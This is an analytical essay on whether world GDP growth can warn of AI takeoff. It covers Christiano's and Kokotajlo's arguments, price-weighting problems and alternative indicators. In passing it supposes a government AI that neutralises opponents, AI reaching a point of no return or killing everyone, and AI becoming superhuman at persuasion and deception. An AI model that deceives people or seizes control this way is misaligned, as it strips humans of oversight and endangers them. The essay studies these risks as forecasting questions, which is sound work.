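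In the second, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents quickly, but too expensive to transform many industries. World output later doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so the takeoff counts as slow even though it was over before most people noticed.

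### The case for watching GDP

The simplest defence of GDP is that it is concrete, though imperfect like every indicator. Kokotajlo prefers a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong thing. That preference is reasonable for a definition but less so for an alarm, because people can argue indefinitely about whether a vague condition has been met.

A stronger objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so economic growth should accelerate somewhat before a catastrophe. Kokotajlo answers that speeding up the world economy would require automating an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 percent, and that by then AI might well be able to do at least one thing that leads to a point of no return. The 30 percent is a guess, and his answer holds only for a large acceleration. A rise in growth from 3 to 4 percent would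 require much less automation, though economists might take years to distinguish it from noise.

Christiano argues that progress will be fairly continuous. He expects weaker AI to be able to raise growth to something like 50 percent before AI can double output in a year, probably years earlier. He treats growth as an indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantage. According to Kokotajlo's later review of his own essay, Christiano still expects growth to speed up before the point of no return, partly because AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so firms could deploy one generation before a much better one exists.

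How much warning this gives depends on how fast AI's output grows. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI might have little effect on GDP until it is close to transforming the world. In a reply, Christiano uses a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output. The table extends the calculation to tenfold annual growth and leaves out growth in human output.

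| Period | Growth in total output if AI output triples yearly | If AI output grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth year before the doubling | 2.4% | 0.01% |
| Third year before | 7% | 0.1% |
| Second year before | 20% | 1% |
| Year before | 50% | 11% |
| First one-year doubling | 100% | 100% |

If AI output triples each year, total output almost doubles in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and ordinary human growth of 3 percent a year takes it past a full doubling. Takeoff is then just slow enough to meet Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, and GDP gives about three years of obvious warning. If AI output grows tenfold each year, GDP gives about one year of warning, minus the time it takes to publish the figures.

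People and AI aren't perfect substitutes, and Christiano thinks the ways they complement each other would slow takeoff. He gives perhaps a 30 percent chance that one such effect, AI's difficulty with long tasks, would by itself make takeoff clearly slow. Even so, he raised his odds of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, mostly for cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. The fast and slow views are therefore closer than their names imply. Yudkowsky is further from Christiano, and in the debate that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises, he expected growth to stay ordinary until AI killed everyone.

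### How abundant goods lose weight

Even if AI transformed production before anything went wrong, measured growth might not show it. Real GDP has no natural unit, so statisticians have to decide how much an extra haircut counts compared with an extra computer. They weight each good by its share of spending. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes the rule for consumption as

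growth = Σ (good's share of spending × growth in its quantity)

If a good accounts for 20 percent of spending, producing 1 percent more of it adds 0.2 percent to total output. As the good becomes abundant, its share of spending can shrink, because its price may fall faster than its quantity rises.

In a hypothetical economy that produces only AI services and personal care by humans, half of all spending initially goes to each. The amount of care stays constant. The output of AI services doubles every year, while their price relative to care falls by three-quarters, so spending on them halves relative to spending on care. For simplicity, the table uses the spending shares at the start of each year.

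| Year | Growth in AI services | AI's share of spending | Growth in real output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 100% | 6% | 6% |

AI services grow at the same rate throughout and end up 32 times as abundant, but measured growth falls from 50 percent to 6 percent. An economist who saw only the last column might conclude that the AI boom was ending.

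The result depends on demand, as revenue does when prices fall, so it can't be determined from the technology alone. If the relative price of AI services fell by only 29 percent each year while their quantity doubled, buyers would spend a growing share of their money on them, reaching 80 percent by the fifth year. GDP growth that year would also be 80 percent.

#### Old prices and new prices

John Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, gives a related example of how measured growth depends on which prices are used. Apples and brass both cost $1 a unit, and people consume three units of each. Then the price of brass falls to 10 cents and people consume 15 units of it, while the price and consumption of apples stay the same. Output triples from $6 to $18 at the old prices, but rises only 36 percent, from $3.30 to $4.50, at the new ones.

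Wentworth concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, but he estimates that a laptop, a smartphone or an internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred times an average income then, if anyone could have made one at all. He infers that a smooth GDP curve is no evidence that AI progress will be smooth. Even after an enormous jump in AI, statisticians using the new prices would give most weight to whatever AI hadn't made cheap, such as old master paintings.

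This overstates the problem for official US figures. Since 1996 the government has used chain-weighting, which measures growth between neighbouring years at their own prices and then links the results. A commenter on Wentworth's essay quotes the statistics bureau as saying it would "in effect, use every year as a base year". In the two-good economy above, output over five years rises 16.5-fold at the first year's prices, only 3 percent at the final prices, and about 2.8-fold when the yearly figures are linked. Chain-weighting therefore keeps the early growth in the total, and Wentworth acknowledges that it registers rapid growth in one sector for a few years before the price falls too far.

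However, AI may not have a high weight in GDP for those few years. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate is about 0.1 percent of world output. If the quantity of their services tripled in a year, that would directly add roughly a quarter of a percentage point to world growth. AI will register strongly in GDP growth only if it takes a large share of spending while its quantity is still growing fast.

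### Why full automation need not raise measured growth

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks choosing a different base year wouldn't fix the weighting problem. Real GDP measures prosperity well only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget in the same way however rich they become, but people spend a smaller share on food as they get richer.

He imagines an economy that produces only food, growing 5 percent a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose number grows 1 percent a year. People still get as much food as they would have without the quartets. But they are increasingly full, so they spend more and more of their money on quartets, and measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1. If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would fall again and end up lower than if nobody had ever invented them, even though the amount of food would be the same.

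Advanced AI could have the same effect on a much larger scale. It might make every existing product almost free while inventing new ones that are scarce at first. Spending would move to the scarce products, as it has moved from the Canterbury Tales, now free online, to new books. Surveys of how much users value free products can't fix this fault in GDP, though they can fix others.

There is also a strong argument that full automation would make growth explosive. If robots can build everything, including more robots, their growth rate is the share of output reinvested times the number of copies each robot can build in a year. Trammell notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so biology does not imply a low limit on this rate. If the mix of goods stayed the same, GDP would grow as fast as the number of robots.

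He considers this a natural central case but is very unsure of it. He gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, permanently holds growth to no more than ten times today's rate. Even without such a bottleneck, he sees a one-in-four chance that growth peaks below that level. Together these give

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

Cotra also used ten times today's growth as the threshold for transformative AI. On Trammell's odds, even if AI ends up automating nearly everything, there is only an even chance that measured growth ever passes that threshold. The odds are one economist's judgement, but he finds such a wide range of outcomes plausible that growth is a poor test.

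The economists Jones and Tonetti give a more familiar reason for slow acceleration, which they call weak links. If a product needs all of its tasks done, the slowest ones limit output. Suppose ten tasks take equal time and AI makes nine of them instant. Output rises tenfold once all the workers move to the tenth task, then stops rising until AI can do that one too. Weak links hold back production itself, while in Trammell's example people are better off than the growth rate suggests.

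### What could replace GDP?

The LessWrong post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* uses the example of computers replacing typists, which a count of typists would have shown but GDP didn't. Most proposed alternatives to GDP similarly look at tasks or companies instead of total output.

The most developed of these measures is in Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It is the share of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" perform, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that adapting the work to AI would be profitable, and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. These conditions make the "if used" idea more specific. A stricter version measures the share that AI could readily automate, which also requires enough computer chips to run AI in place of everyone doing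 those tasks.

AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to a $100 trillion world economy, since about half of world output goes to workers. Davidson's median estimate for going from 20 to 100 percent is three years, with a one-in-ten chance that it takes less than about four months. If firms needed three years to deploy the AI that could automate 20 percent, its full effect on GDP would arrive at about the time AI could automate all cognitive tasks.

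The task share is hard to measure, though. The economy has no fixed list of tasks, new ones keep appearing, and the share depends on how much the AI is allowed to cost. Davidson used sales as a shortcut. He reasoned that automating 1 percent of tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year, so an AI market of $10 billion to $100 billion suggested that AI could automate less than 1 percent. By the same shortcut, the generative AI industry's $175 billion in mid-2026 gives about a third of 1 percent. But low sales may only mean that firms have been slow to buy, which is the problem that measuring the task share was meant to avoid.

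| Indicator | Why it might move before world GDP | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GDP of the leading country | Growth should speed up there first | Still needs wide deployment |
| Market value of AI companies | Investors respond to expected profits | Investors can be wrong, and prices also reflect competition |
| Share of tasks AI could perform | Doesn't wait for firms to adopt AI | No agreed list of tasks or cost limit |
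| Share of AI research that AI could automate | AI research may be easier to automate than most work | Companies hold most of the evidence |
| Energy use | Needs no price weights | More efficient AI can do more with the same energy |

Kokotajlo thinks the market value of leading AI projects is a significantly better measure than GDP, though still not a great one. Trammell suggests using energy consumption to measure how quickly civilisation consumes physical resources, and doubts that any single number can replace GDP for every purpose.

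Automation of AI research is probably the best early indicator for Kokotajlo's concern. Davidson expects that if this research is easier to automate than other work, AI will be able to do most of it before it can do 20 percent of tasks elsewhere. That would speed up development of the next models while barely affecting GDP. But this indicator doesn't directly measure persuasion or deception, and Davidson notes that his framework can't predict when AI will become superhuman at either. Outsiders would also need regular, comparable reports from the labs to use this indicator. Anthropic's disclosure that AI may soon dramatically accelerate its progress is the right kind of warning, but it doesn't give outsiders data they can track over time.

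### How the years since 2020 bear on the dispute

In 2020, people told Kokotajlo that anyone who saw a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2032 should see nearly the same chance of 8 percent world economic growth by 2025. Growth in 2025 was far below that. Yet AI had advanced from GPT-3 to agents that did professional software work, and by mid-2026 the best agents could complete one in six freelance projects. Low growth was therefore a poor reason to expect slow progress in capability. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos also resembles, on a small scale, his scenario in which the best AI isn't for sale. His central claim remains untested, because neither a growth explosion nor a clear point of no return has occurred.

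Christiano can cite AI revenue as evidence against the fast-takeoff view. In 2023 he proposed treating that view as an even spread of probability, on a logarithmic scale from $10 million to $10 trillion, over how large AI's yearly economic impact would get before takeoff. Reaching $100 billion covers four of the six factors of ten in that range, so the chance of passing it before takeoff would be one in three. The two leading labs' combined run rate has now passed that level, which should shift the odds by a factor of three toward a view on which this was almost certain.

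Supporters of a fast takeoff can reply that they never made such a bet. They may expect today's kind of AI to become a large industry and a different kind to cause the takeoff. That position is consistent, but it predicts little about the years before the takeoff. AI revenue has at least weakened the idea that AI would stay economically trivial until then.

Short timelines now make Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff harder to meet. If the first one-year doubling of world output starts in 2032, a slow takeoff requires growth averaging about 19 percent a year over four years, beginning by 2028. Forecasters who expect AI to automate coding by 2028 and transform the economy soon afterwards can't easily also expect such growth to begin by then.

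The labs' revenue growth in 2026 supports both sides, depending on which months are used. If their revenue is treated as AI output in Christiano's simple model, the early-2026 pace of 7.5-fold a year would produce a fast takeoff, with world output rising by only about a third in the four years before the first year in which it doubled. At 2.4-fold a year, the top of the range since August, output would more than triple over those four years, and GDP would give ample warning.
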